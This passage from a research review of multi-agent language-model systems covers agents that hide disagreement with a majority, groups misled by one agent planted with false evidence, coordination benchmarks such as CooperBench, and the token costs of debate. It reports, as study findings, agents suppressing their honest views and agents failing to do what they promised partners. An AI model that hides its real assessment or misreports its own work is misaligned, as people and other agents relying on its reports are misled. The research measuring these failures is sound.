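The method needs far more computation than the length of its transcript suggests. Before each message enters the discussion, the system tries every available intervention, and for each one it generates the resulting message and asks all the agents for their new beliefs. With four agents and four interventions, that takes about 20 model calls per message. The controller's cost term counts only the words in the transcript.

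Human groups with a language model facilitating their joint discussion also revealed more private facts about the right candidate than groups without one, according to *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026).

### Evidence that agents do not believe

Agents can receive a fact or a correct answer and still not be persuaded by it. Mansuri and colleagues studied this by giving some agents enough evidence to solve the task alone, so that the group began with a correct minority. After each round, they asked every agent for its answer in a separate query and told it that nobody would see the reply.

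They model the outcome with three rates. An agent that disagrees with the visible majority hides its disagreement with probability $c$. If it does so, it adopts the majority's answer as its own with probability $a$. The third rate, $\gamma$, measures how much more often voiced disagreement leads agents to the right answer than away from it. When nearly everyone is wrong, each round multiplies the share of agents that privately hold the right answer by about

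$$1 + (1-c)\gamma - ca.$$

The correct minority therefore grows only if $c$ is below

$$c^* = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + a}.$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.6 and $a$ is 0.5, the threshold is about 55%. A correct minority grows by 16% per round if agents hide 40% of their disagreements, and shrinks by 17% if they hide 70%. The model assumes that agents that reconsider tend to reach the right answer. In a hidden profile, they can do so only if an agent discloses the relevant facts.

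Results from nine models broadly matched the predictions. Agents told to answer honestly hid less and gained more from discussion, while the opposite was true of agents told to value cohesion. Reasoning models hid their disagreements less often than other models, but they adopted the majority's answer so readily that they stayed above their threshold under every instruction. Turning off reasoning in the same model made discussion more useful.

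In a follow-up with four models, Mansuri and colleagues controlled how often agents hid their disagreement. Discussion lost nearly all its benefit when agents were made to hide it every time. Preventing them from hiding it helped only GPT-4o mini, because the other models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, already gave the same answers in public and in private. Telling agents to speak up therefore helps little if they have privately changed their minds. The agents in these tests could send only a recommendation and at most one clue per message, so the results may differ when agents can argue freely.

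Agents must also recognise false evidence. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) divided medical and disaster reports among agents, gave one agent false evidence and added false facts to the shared information. Across GPT, Gemini and Qwen models, groups answered the question correctly 64.7% of the time but identified the misleading agent only 14.3% of the time. They scored 43.1% on reconstructing the true facts. GPT-5 answered 86.2% of one set of medical questions correctly but identified the misleading agent in only 10.9% of cases.

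A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the agents have worked out which facts are true. Often the question didn't depend on the false facts, which remained in the group's shared record and could mislead the agents later. Wan and colleagues improved all three scores with a procedure that compares conflicting claims, requests supporting evidence from the other agents and checks each shared fact before anyone answers. The average relative gain was 309% in identifying the misleading agent but only 17.6% in answering the question.

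### Evidence that agents do not combine

Forced disclosure worked so well in HiddenBench partly because the agents had only a few sentences to combine. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of 2 to 100 agents on 30 computational tasks. In an easy task, each agent holds part of a list of numbers, and every agent must report the largest number in the whole list. Ten agents could do this with 18 short messages if nine sent their largest number to the tenth, which then sent each of them the answer. In a hard task, the agents must sort the whole list.

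DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded 36.9% of the time, GPT-OSS-120B 16.9% and Qwen3-Next-80B 8.2%. These rates partly reflect the difficulty of the tasks themselves, so Liu and colleagues also gave all the data to one agent. GPT-OSS-120B lost 15% to 49% of its single-agent success rate when the data was divided between two agents. With 50 agents, it lost 80% to 100% on the two harder levels.

Liu and colleagues conclude that agents exchange enough information but fail to combine it. Their main evidence is that DeepSeek scored 88.0% for partial correctness on the easiest level but only 62.0% for exact answers. However, partial correctness on that level means an agent's answer was close to the right one. An agent could come close because it had all the numbers but made a mistake, or because it was missing a few of them, so the scores alone don't show whether agents failed to exchange information or failed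 to combine it.

Wan and colleagues found some evidence that agents have trouble combining or passing on facts even when none are false. In two comparisons, dividing reliable information among agents lowered their scores for reconstructing the facts by about 34% relative to a system with the full record. Accuracy on the questions fell by only 6.9% and 12.4%, since an answer may depend on only a few of the facts.

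The PACE test suggests that the order in which evidence arrives also matters. Even when every agent received all ten criteria from the second round on, debate was 11 points less accurate than a single agent that had them from the start, probably because the debating agents had already chosen the decoy and read messages in its favour.

Success in Silo-Bench also depended on how the agents communicated. DeepSeek succeeded 40% of the time when agents broadcast messages to everyone and 32% when they used shared files. GPT-OSS did best with messages to chosen recipients, succeeding 20% of the time, compared with 14% for broadcasts. Shared files did worse than messages in most cases, even though agents passed on about as much information through files as through broadcasts. A shared workspace was enough when two agents each needed a single number from the other, but it worked less well than messages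 when many agents had to assemble an answer from many parts.

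## Experiments on long tasks with tools and code

Most of the agents discussed so far answered questions from text they had at the start. Agents that search the web, edit files or run programs must find much of what they need as they work, and each step depends on the results of the last. A team can divide this work so that its members learn different things and have something to report, but it must also combine what they produce.

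### Who can message whom

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, December 2025, revised 2026) compares a single agent with four kinds of team. It tests 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design. The nine models range from Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3.7 to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each team has three working agents, and two of the team designs add a coordinator.

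| Design | Who can message whom | Average turns per task | Extra turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Nobody | 7.2 | None |
| Independent | Agents send their outputs to an aggregator, but nothing to each other | 11.4 | 58% |
| Decentralised | Every agent can message every other, over three rounds of debate | 26.1 | 263% |
| Centralised | The coordinator and each worker can message each other, but workers cannot | 27.7 | 285% |
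| Hybrid | As in the centralised design, plus limited messages among workers | 44.3 | 515% |

A turn is one step of an agent's loop, where the model reads its context and responds, often by using a tool. Kim and colleagues call the extra turns "coordination overhead". They estimated one overhead figure for each design and applied it to every benchmark, so the actual overhead on a particular task may be quite different.

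### Work that divides and work that does not

Whether a team helped depended heavily on the task. The table shows average success rates across models. (Three of the figures for independent agents are approximate because they come from rounded relative changes.)

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent agents | Central coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (questions for a junior analyst) | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% |
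| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% |
| WorkBench (office tasks such as email and calendars) | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts across websites) | 31.8% | about 21% | 31.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing reported software problems) | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |

On financial analysis, a central coordinator raised success by 28 points, a relative gain of 80.8%. On PlanCraft, where each step has to follow the one before, all four kinds of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. The decentralised design did best on BrowseComp-Plus (34.7%) and WorkBench (66.4%), but beat a single agent by only about 3 points on each. Across all the benchmarks and team designs, the average relative change was −0.3%.

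The agents' logs suggest that the two extremes differ because several agents can divide up the sources, while a single agent worked through them one at a time and covered too few. To answer a question about a merger, one agent can follow the regulatory news while another reads the company's filings and a third looks at its operations. The coordinator then combines their findings.

To craft a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks onto the crafting grid and crafts the wall. A coordinated team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. But looking up a recipe takes one step, and every agent can already see the inventory, so the first two agents had nothing useful to tell the third.

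Even in finance, agents achieved much of the gain without talking while they worked. Independent agents gained about 20 points over a single agent, compared with 28 for the centralised team. Exchanging messages with the coordinator could account for at most the remaining 8 points, which also include any benefit from planning how to divide the work, having a coordinator check the results and taking more than twice as many turns.

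### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This is plausible because few failures are left to correct, which is also why debate can hurt an accurate group. The rule correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 pairings of a model with SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench. However, each pairing used only 20 tasks, so a typical success rate has a margin of error of about 20 points.

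The statistical support for the threshold is weaker than the paper suggests. The threshold comes from a regression with a negative interaction between a single agent's success rate and the number of agents, meaning that adding agents helps less as the single agent's success rate rises. The interaction's p-value is 0.004 in the ordinary analysis but rises to 0.105 when the analysis accounts for correlation between results on the same benchmark, so the effect could be due to chance.

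Kim and colleagues nevertheless describe the finding as robust, citing a p-value of 0.004 from the corrected analysis. But that p-value is for a different term, which shows only that success rates are higher overall on tasks where a single agent does well. The 45% figure also depends on the agent-count coefficient, which is indistinguishable from zero.

A single agent's success rate is not enough to choose a design. On Terminal-Bench, single agents were well below the threshold, yet adding a coordinator made performance worse. On WorkBench, they were well above it, yet the decentralised team did slightly better. In the journal version of the study, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues call the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle", which fits the evidence better.

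The full regression has a cross-validated R squared of 0.373, meaning it accounts for about 37% of the variation in success rates among configurations it was not fitted to. A much simpler version using only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so measures of message frequency, overhead and duplicated work add very little.

The regression is better at ranking designs than at predicting success rates. It correctly predicted the best design in 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice. But when Kim and colleagues applied it to three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3.0, it ranked the hybrid design first for all three, and another design did better in each case. The best team scored between 48% and 50% with these models. GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and the Gemini models about 35%,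 so the weaker single agents gained more from a team, as the threshold rule would predict.

### Turns, tokens and votes

Kim and colleagues intended to give every design the same computing budget and describe matching the total number of iterations, or steps. But a step that includes reading teammates' messages can use far more tokens than one that does not.

Even the published iteration limits look unequal. A single agent could take up to 10 iterations, and the decentralised team up to 27. The centralised team had three workers, each of which could take up to three iterations per round for up to five rounds. This allowed up to 45 iterations, excluding the coordinator's work.

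The paper also states that all the designs used the same number of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per trial. Its efficiency figures are hard to reconcile with this. The hybrid team's average success rate was only 3% lower than the single agent's in relative terms, but its successes per 1,000 tokens were 80% lower. If the token totals had been equal, both measures would have fallen by the same proportion. Perhaps the equal totals leave out the text that agents had to read.

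Teams lost on PlanCraft even though they took more turns, so a fairer budget would probably not change that result. The gain in finance may partly come from the extra turns, since the centralised team took almost four times as many as the single agent. No single agent in this study could keep searching for as long as the team did.

In the independent design, the aggregator joins the agents' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. If two of three agents found the right figure, a vote would return it, but the joined text would also contain the wrong one. The design's poor results are therefore weak evidence against majority voting, or against running several agents separately and choosing the best attempt.

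Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for agents under a coordinator. These numbers estimate the extra work that errors cause, based on the tokens in the logs. The effect on failures was much smaller. Single agents failed about 53% of the time and independent teams about 63%, a ratio of roughly 1.2.

### Two agents changing the same code

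Finance questions split into nearly independent parts, but programmers often have to change the same lines of code. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether pairs of agents could coordinate such changes by sending messages. In one task, both agents must extend a function in Jinja, a library for filling in web page templates. The function sorts items into groups. One agent adds an option to treat "CA" and "ca" as different groups, and the other adds an option to return the groups in reverse order.

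The benchmark, from January 2026, has 652 such tasks from 12 open-source libraries. Each agent sees only its own feature and works in a separate copy of the code. It can take up to 100 actions, including sending messages to its partner. When both agents have finished, a program merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines, and the researchers checked that all of them can work together. For comparison, a single agent implements both features.

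| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents with messages | Two agents without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 25.9% | 27.3% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2% | 14.0% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 21.6% | 13.3% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 6.3% | 4.6% | 3.4% |

Khatua and colleagues report that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 pairs succeed about 25% of the time, roughly half the solo rate. Their detailed counts give a slightly higher ratio, with pairs succeeding 55% to 58% as often as a single agent. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) had already found that models that do well alone can do worse when they collaborate.

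The drop from one agent to two measures the cost of dividing this work between agents that cannot see each other's code. The single agent knows what both features require, edits one copy and has nothing to merge. Each paired agent lacks half of that information unless its partner supplies it. A task of about 100 lines also leaves little to gain from dividing the labour, at least in accuracy. (Khatua and colleagues did not set out to measure whether pairs finish sooner.)

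The difference between the last two columns is the effect of the messages themselves. On average, pairs with messages did 0.5 points worse than pairs without them, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

### Why the messages did not help

The agents used the message tool for as much as 20% of their actions, and their messages were split almost equally among plans, questions and updates. The one clear benefit of messaging was that most of the models had fewer merge conflicts, which arise when two agents change the same lines.

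With GPT-5 and an ordinary merge program, pairs with messages passed the tests on 20.4% of tasks, compared with 13.9% for pairs without. Khatua and colleagues then applied a program that keeps both agents' changes and a small language model that resolves trivial conflicts, which raised both kinds of pair to 27.9%. The messages had mostly prevented problems that better merging could fix afterwards without using any of the agents' actions.

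Agents that shared a plan in their first message had conflicts 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% for the rest. Pairs that avoided conflicts also mentioned specific line numbers more often. These are correlations, and agents may plan better on tasks where the changes are easier to separate.

Agents can agree on where to edit without agreeing on what the code should do. In the Jinja task, the agents exchanged ten messages totalling more than 3,000 words, almost all about line numbers and the order of edits. One agent said the default should be case-insensitive. The other reported adding the option with a case-sensitive default, and neither noticed the contradiction. A merge program cannot detect this kind of mistake either, because nothing is wrong with the text of the two changes.

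Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find the causes. They attributed 42% of the failures to wrong expectations, where an agent had been told about its partner's work but acted as if that work did not exist. In another 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. The remaining 26% were failures to communicate, such as not answering a direct question.

Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes an exchange of the first kind. One agent warned its partner that adding a section of code to both copies would cause a conflict. The partner replied that it would add the whole section, including the first agent's part. According to the CooperBench paper, the merged program kept the partner's version, which contained an error, and the tests failed.

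An agent in this set-up cannot check its partner's promises because it cannot open the partner's copy of the code. In a shared workspace, it could at least see whether the promised lines were there. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents could send their partners the exact function definitions they have written, so that the partners have something definite to build on.

The percentages describe runs in which pairs failed, and a single agent would also have failed many of those tasks. GPT-5 failed 337 of the 652 tasks alone and 469 in pairs, so pairing added a net 132 failures.

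### A lead that delegates and workers that report

Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) organise their teams quite differently in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*. A lead agent receives the task and can hand parts of it to workers, which share its workspace. The researchers, mostly from the AI company Cohere, published the study in October 2026. They used three versions of GPT-5.6, called Sol, Terra and Luna in descending order of capability.

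The main benchmark, ProgramBench, has 200 tasks. In each, agents receive a program they can run but not read, together with its documentation, and must write a new program that behaves the same way. Hidden tests determine the score.

In the standard version, agents cannot chat, but the lead writes an assignment for each worker, which is all the worker learns about the task from the lead. When the worker finishes, the system delivers its final message to the lead. The lead can also give the same worker another assignment, and the worker keeps its earlier context.

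| Sol agents | Score out of 100 | Cost per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, brief instructions | 52.1 | $0.24 | 1.9 |
| Team, brief instructions, lead waits for workers | 61.8 | $1.28 | 6.5 |
| Team, brief instructions, lead keeps working | 55.9 | $0.91 | 2.6 |
| One agent, detailed instructions | 57.7 | $0.38 | 2.5 |
| Team, detailed instructions, lead waits for workers | 63.1 | $2.29 | 9.5 |
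| Team, detailed instructions, lead keeps working | 63.2 | $2.55 | 7.6 |

Teams scored 4 to 10 points higher than a single agent with the same instructions, but cost roughly four to seven times as much in these comparisons (Samway and colleagues report an overall range of three to seven times). The teams also took longer, even when the lead agent kept working alongside its workers.

With brief instructions, the team whose lead kept working while its workers ran did worse than a single agent with detailed instructions, which cost less than half as much. These leads often acted on partial results or finished before their workers had reported, so the workers' findings added to the team's cost but had no effect on the final program. When detailed instructions told the lead to collect every report first, the disadvantage disappeared.

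Samway and colleagues deliberately did not match budgets, so the scores alone do not show that a team is the best use of the money. A single agent with detailed instructions could make six attempts for the price of one full team and compare them with the original program, which it is allowed to run. The study does not test this alternative.

Not every model makes a good lead. With brief instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 hardly ever delegated, and its teams scored the same as a single agent. Claude Haiku 4.5 delegated readily, but its teams cost about twice as much as a single agent and scored no higher.

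### What the workers should do

The study also varied the stage at which the lead could use its workers. When Sol workers only explored the original program and planned, while the lead wrote and tested the code itself, the team scored 63.4 at a cost of $1.12, matching the full team's score at about half the cost. The score was 59.6 when workers only wrote code and 60.0 when they only tested.

Planning is the stage when workers learn something the lead does not know. The team can learn how the original program behaves only by running it, so each worker can try different inputs and return with facts that nobody else has. Dividing the exploration therefore divides the information among the workers, and their final reports pool it.

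Cheaper workers were good enough for planning. A Sol lead with Luna planners achieved 47.5% of the gain of an all-Sol planning team for 13.9% of the added cost. When Luna workers wrote the code instead of planning, the team scored slightly below a single Sol agent.

The best stage for using workers depends on what the task leaves unspecified. In Commit0, a set of 16 tasks, agents receive the layout of a program and its tests, so they have less to discover. Workers were most useful there for writing code.

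### Larger teams

With a Sol lead and Luna workers, increasing the number of planners from two to sixteen raised the score by 2.2 points. The planners ran the original program 109 times instead of 15, and their reports grew from about 17,000 to 75,000 characters in total. With sixteen planners, the team came within 1.4 points of an all-Sol team and cost 70% less.

Adding coders or testers beyond four did not improve scores. The scores of both kinds of team fell slightly between four and sixteen workers, by amounts that could be due to chance. The coders rarely wrote to the same file, so conflicting edits were not the problem. As teams grew, each coder received a smaller piece of the same plan. Coders hardly ran the original program, and the lead made five or six final checks whether it had two pieces to combine or sixteen.

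In CooperBench, where agents have no lead, success on 46 tasks fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is unavoidable if each agent adds another feature that must work. But if features succeeded independently at the rate implied by the two-agent result, success would be about 57% with three agents and 47% with four, so the actual decline was larger than this simple calculation predicts.

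Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents. Gemini 2.0 Flash teams did best with seven agents, while decentralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer.

In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) put the best size for a web-development team at about eight agents, the size that used the fewest tokens per agent in tests on eight tasks with one Kimi K2 model. Total token use kept rising as teams grew, and the measure does not account for software quality, so the result is no reason to prefer eight agents to one.

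### Direct messages on top of reports

Samway and colleagues then gave every agent a tool for messaging any other agent that was still working. Assignments and final reports remained in place, so the change in score measures the effect of further messaging after the work has been divided. The table shows teams with detailed instructions whose leads kept working.

| Lead and workers | Messages to the lead, per task | Messages from the lead | Messages between workers | Workers' message attempts that failed | Change in score |
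|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Sol | 14.2 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1% | +0.4 ± 1.2 |
| All Terra | 11.7 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0% | −1.4 ± 1.5 |
| All Luna | 10.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 50% | −7.1 ± 2.3 |
| Sol lead, Luna workers | 12.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 55% | −1.3 ± 1.2 |
| Terra lead, Luna workers | 12.8 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 50% | −3.5 ± 1.5 |

For the two stronger models, the changes are within the margin of error. Luna teams lost 7.1 points here and 4.4 with brief instructions.

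The messages mostly contained information the lead was about to receive anyway. Sol workers with brief instructions typically sent them 82% of the way through their work, shortly before the system delivered their final reports. Those with detailed instructions wrote earlier and included interim findings, failed checks and questions. The most common question was where to find the original program after a worker had overwritten it, and the Sol lead usually answered within seconds. These answers were useful to the worker but didn't raise the team's score.

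Luna's losses are harder to explain. About half of its workers' attempts to send a message failed, usually because they used the tool incorrectly or addressed an agent that did not exist. But Luna workers' messages failed just as often under a Sol lead, and that team lost only 1.3 points. The lead's ability to handle messages may therefore matter more than workers' failed attempts to send them. Luna leads replied to 9% of their workers' questions, while Sol leads with Sol workers replied to 74%.

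Workers rarely messaged one another, even when Samway and colleagues told them to treat the other agents as collaborators. In Sol teams, this instruction raised messages between workers from 0.7 to 1.0 per task. The lead could still keep track of the whole program on these tasks, and Samway and colleagues expect direct communication between workers to matter more on projects too large for any one agent to follow.

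Kim and colleagues' hybrid design is a rougher version of the same test, because it adds messages among workers to a team that already has a coordinator. It scored lower than the centralised design in finance (60.4% against 63.1%), higher on PlanCraft (34.6% against 28.2%) and about the same on WorkBench and SWE-bench Verified, and it took 60% more turns than the centralised design. In both studies, the coordinator or lead already passed on assignments and collected results, so further messages could add little. The CooperBench pairs had no one in that role, so redundancy cannot explain why messages failed to help them.

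## Token costs and ways to reduce them

The extra messages in those coding teams helped little, but the agents still used tokens to write and read them. Token use is easiest to calculate for a debate, where every agent does the same thing in each round.

### The cost of a debate in single answers

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi measures a debate by the number of separate answers that would use as many tokens. Suppose one answer takes $c_p$ tokens of prompt and $\ell$ tokens of reply. A debate among $K$ agents over $T$ rounds, counting the first answers as a round, makes $KT$ calls to the model, each with its own prompt and reply. From the second round on, every agent also reads the latest replies of the other $K-1$ agents. This adds $K(K-1)$ replies of $\ell$ tokens in each of $T-1$ rounds, so the total is

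$$KT(c_p+\ell) + (T-1)K(K-1)\,\ell.$$

Dividing by the $c_p+\ell$ tokens of a single answer gives the cost in answers:

$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)\,r, \qquad r = \frac{\ell}{c_p+\ell}.$$

For example, with a prompt of 820 tokens and a reply of 180, $r$ is 0.18. Five agents that debate for three rounds make 15 calls and read 40 replies, so the debate uses as many tokens as $15 + 40 \times 0.18 = 22.2$ separate answers, or 22,200 tokens. The formula fits Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's five-agent, three-round debate on MMLU-Pro, which used about 22.4 times as many tokens as an average separate answer.

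The cost grows faster if each prompt repeats the whole discussion. In round $t$, every agent then reads all $K$ replies from each of the $t-1$ earlier rounds, and the total becomes

$$k_{\text{full}} = KT + \tfrac{1}{2}K^2T(T-1)\,r.$$

The number of rounds now appears squared. For five agents with an $r$ of 0.18, the costs in answers are:

| Rounds | Reading only the latest replies | Reading the full history |
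|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 28.5 |
| 6 | 48.0 | 97.5 |
| 10 | 82.4 | 252.5 |

In the three-round debate, about two-thirds of the cost comes from calling the model 15 times and the rest from reading replies. If the agents still wrote 180 tokens each but shared only a 20-token answer, the cost would fall from 22.2 answers to 15.8. To save more, the system has to make fewer calls. Shortening messages saves more when agents share long reasoning. With an $r$ of 0.9, the same debate costs as much as 51 answers, and reading accounts for 36 of them.

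### Tokens, money, delay and context space

Two methods that use the same number of tokens can differ in price, speed and the context space they need. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore records six resources (reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, time, separate samples and tool calls) and compares methods on each one separately.

In the example, the debate takes in 19,500 tokens and writes 2,700. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, the debate costs about as much as 19 separate answers rather than 22, because a larger share of its tokens is input. It is slower than a vote because its three rounds must run in succession, while 22 separate answers can run at the same time. The context space needed depends on the longest prompt. In the third round, an agent's prompt includes 720 tokens of messages if it reads only the latest replies, and 1,800 if it reads the full history.

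Caching can lower the price and the delay. Providers can store the results of processing the start of a prompt and reuse them for later prompts. Parakhin (2026) notes in *Token Coherence* that this works only if the later prompt starts with exactly the same text. The cached text still takes up context space.

A vote benefits more from caching than a debate does, because its prompts are all identical, while the messages in a debate are new text. If cached input costs a tenth of the normal price, the example debate again costs about as much as 22 answers. Caching also works better when the system adds new messages at the end of the prompt. If each agent's prompt opens with a different role, or if the system edits an early message, the provider has to reprocess everything after that point.

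Communication delays can matter more than token use. *Communication to Completion* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) simulated software teams in which an email takes at least 9 minutes, a chat message 3 and a meeting 30. On a 40-hour task, GPT-4o agents that weighed these delays before communicating spent 7.0 hours communicating and finished in 24.8 hours. Agents that could communicate without delays spent 14.6 hours communicating and finished in 28.0 hours. Agents that never communicated took 33.5 hours, and agents that communicated on a fixed schedule took 36.3 hours. The simulation builds in some of the benefit of communication, because an agent's work counts in proportion to a score for how well it understands the task, and only communication raises that score.

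### Costs in running systems

In a June 2025 account of its research agents, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic reported that agents typically used about four times as many tokens as chats, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many as chats. Multi-agent systems therefore used almost four times as many tokens as ordinary agents, which is close to the ratio of turns for Kim and colleagues' centralised teams. Some of the difference may come from the tasks, since people probably give longer jobs to a team of research agents than to a chatbot.

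On Anthropic's internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 workers outperformed Claude Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided the list among its workers and succeeded, while the single agent searched for the items one at a time and failed.

The team probably used far more tokens, so the division of work may not account for the whole gain. The blog post *Multi-Agent Systems Are Really About Designing Parallel Work* reports that Anthropic found token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance on BrowseComp, a test of web research. That correlation doesn't show whether a single agent would have done as well with the same number of tokens.

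Many of the tokens in multi-agent systems repeat text that the system has already processed. *AgentTaxo*, which sorts agents into planners, reasoners and verifiers, calls this duplication a "communication tax". Parakhin cites measurements in which 86% of tokens were duplicates in groups with a flat structure and 72% in groups arranged in a line. Some duplication is useful, because an agent that needs a document has to read it even if another agent already has.

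In *Phase-Scheduled Multi-Agent Systems for Token-Efficient Coordination*, Dubey (2026) tries to measure how many tokens are wasted on context that agents read but do not act on. Dubey reports that teams of five code-review agents use 42,000 to 71,000 tokens per run and that 29% to 38% of these are wasted, which would be roughly 12,000 to 27,000 tokens. The figures are weak evidence because Dubey gives no source for them and does not explain how redundant context was identified. The paper also contains a serious error elsewhere, giving a probability as 0.3% when its own formula yields about 20%.

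Input accounts for 54% of tokens in agentic software engineering, according to *Where do all the tokens go in agentic software engineering?*, a newsletter article from Research-Driven Engineering Leadership. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, input would be only about 19% of the bill. Removing repeated input may therefore cut the bill by a much smaller percentage than it cuts the token count.

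### Consulting other agents only when needed

A debate's token use depends mostly on the number of calls, so the most direct way to reduce it is to skip debates that are unlikely to change the answer. In the system that Yoa and colleagues propose, an agent consults others only when it is uncertain. The system classes the agent as uncertain if any token in its final answer had a low probability, or if the model spread its probability over many alternatives at any point in that answer. If so, a second agent criticises the answer and the first agent revises it. If the first agent is still uncertain, the system calls on a supporting agent and then, optionally, an expert. It stops as soon as the first agent is confident.

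The comparison includes a vote over seven answers and a debate among three agents. The table shows accuracy and average tokens per question.

| Model and benchmark | One answer | Vote over seven | Debate | Consulting when uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, MATH-500 | 80.0% with 700 | 86.4% with 5,200 | 74.8% with 11,800 | 87.2% with 1,100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, hardest MATH problems | 55.7% with 1,000 | 56.7% with 7,400 | 56.0% with 20,300 | 57.1% with 1,800 |
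| Gemini 2.0 Flash, GSM-Symbolic | 88.4% with 400 | 91.2% with 2,600 | 88.6% with 5,600 | 93.4% with 400 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, MATH-500 | 73.0% with 1,000 | 73.8% with 7,300 | 73.8% with 16,100 | 74.2% with 1,800 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, hardest MATH problems | 79.8% with 1,600 | 84.7% with 11,700 | 86.4% with 29,100 | 86.6% with 2,600 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, GSM-Symbolic | 94.4% with 300 | 94.8% with 2,400 | 93.2% with 5,900 | 94.8% with 500 |

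Selective consultation matched or beat the vote in all six cases with 15% to 25% of the vote's tokens, though most of its leads in accuracy are too small to distinguish from chance. Yoa and colleagues also ran the procedure five times on MATH-500 and took a vote over the results. This scored 88.0% with 5,400 tokens, while the plain vote scored 86.4% with 5,200.

These results call for caution for two reasons. First, Yoa and colleagues define cost by the tokens that agents write, so their counts may leave out what the agents read. Second, GPT-4.1 mini scored higher on the hardest problems than on MATH-500, which covers a range of difficulty, so the scoring may have marked some correct answers wrong on one of the two sets.

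The method also depends on how well confidence predicts accuracy. In a combined sample from both models on MATH-500, answers were right 85.5% of the time when their least likely token had a probability of at least 0.99, and 50.9% of the time when that probability was below 0.5. About one in seven of the most confident answers was therefore wrong, and a system that consults only when confidence is low will not review them.

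Confidence is a poorer guide on harder questions. In *SVR-MAD*, Jiang, Shahout and colleagues (2026) tested groups of six agents on olympiad-style math problems. When at least four agents were right at first, the most confident agent was right 67% to 87% of the time, depending on the model and the measure of confidence. When only one agent was right at first, this fell to between 5% and 34%.

Jiang and colleagues therefore test whether an agent's answer survives a challenge:

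1. Six agents answer separately, and the system picks the agent with the highest confidence.
2. That agent reads responses from two or three agents that disagree with it, in separate exchanges.
3. If it keeps its answer every time, the system returns that answer and stops.
4. Otherwise its score falls, and the system next tests whichever agent now has the highest score. If no agent passes before the budget runs out, the group votes.

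The score is the number of times the agent kept its answer minus the number of times it changed it, divided by the number of challenges. An agent that keeps its answer in two of three challenges scores 1/3. An agent with sound reasoning should be harder to talk out of its answer, although a stubborn agent can also score high with a wrong one. When only one of the six agents was right at first, the agent with the highest score was right 47% to 49% of the time.

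The main results cover the math problems and HLE, a set of expert-level exam questions:

| Model and benchmark | Vote over six answers | Most accurate other debate | SVR-MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, math | 36.7% with 45,400 tokens | 42.1% with 131,400 | 42.8% with 82,100 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, math | 31.8% with 20,200 | 40.1% with 234,600 | 41.5% with 91,700 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HLE | 13.9% with 14,100 | 21.0% with 67,700 | 21.4% with 39,100 |
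| DeepSeek-V3.1, HLE | 14.1% with 9,800 | 16.7% with 71,700 | 16.7% with 30,300 |

SVR-MAD was about as accurate as the best of the other debate methods and used 38% to 61% fewer tokens. It was also 2.6 to 9.7 points more accurate than the vote, but it used 1.8 to 4.5 times as many tokens. A vote over roughly 11 to 27 answers would have used the same number of tokens, but Jiang and colleagues did not test this.

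They also left out every question on which all six agents gave the same first answer. A debate rarely has anything to correct when the agents already agree, so the gain over the vote would be smaller on a full benchmark. If a quarter of the questions were unanimous, a gain of 6 points on the rest would be 4.5 points overall.

In *Cost-Effective Communication*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues auction the right to speak. Each agent drafts a message, and a trained network predicts how much it would help the team. The agent's bid is this value divided by the message's length, and the auction selects the messages with the highest total bid that fit within a token budget. Depending on its bid, an agent sends its full text, a summary or only keywords, and it stays silent if the bid is zero. Like COCOM's gate, the auction relies on a learned estimate of a message's value.

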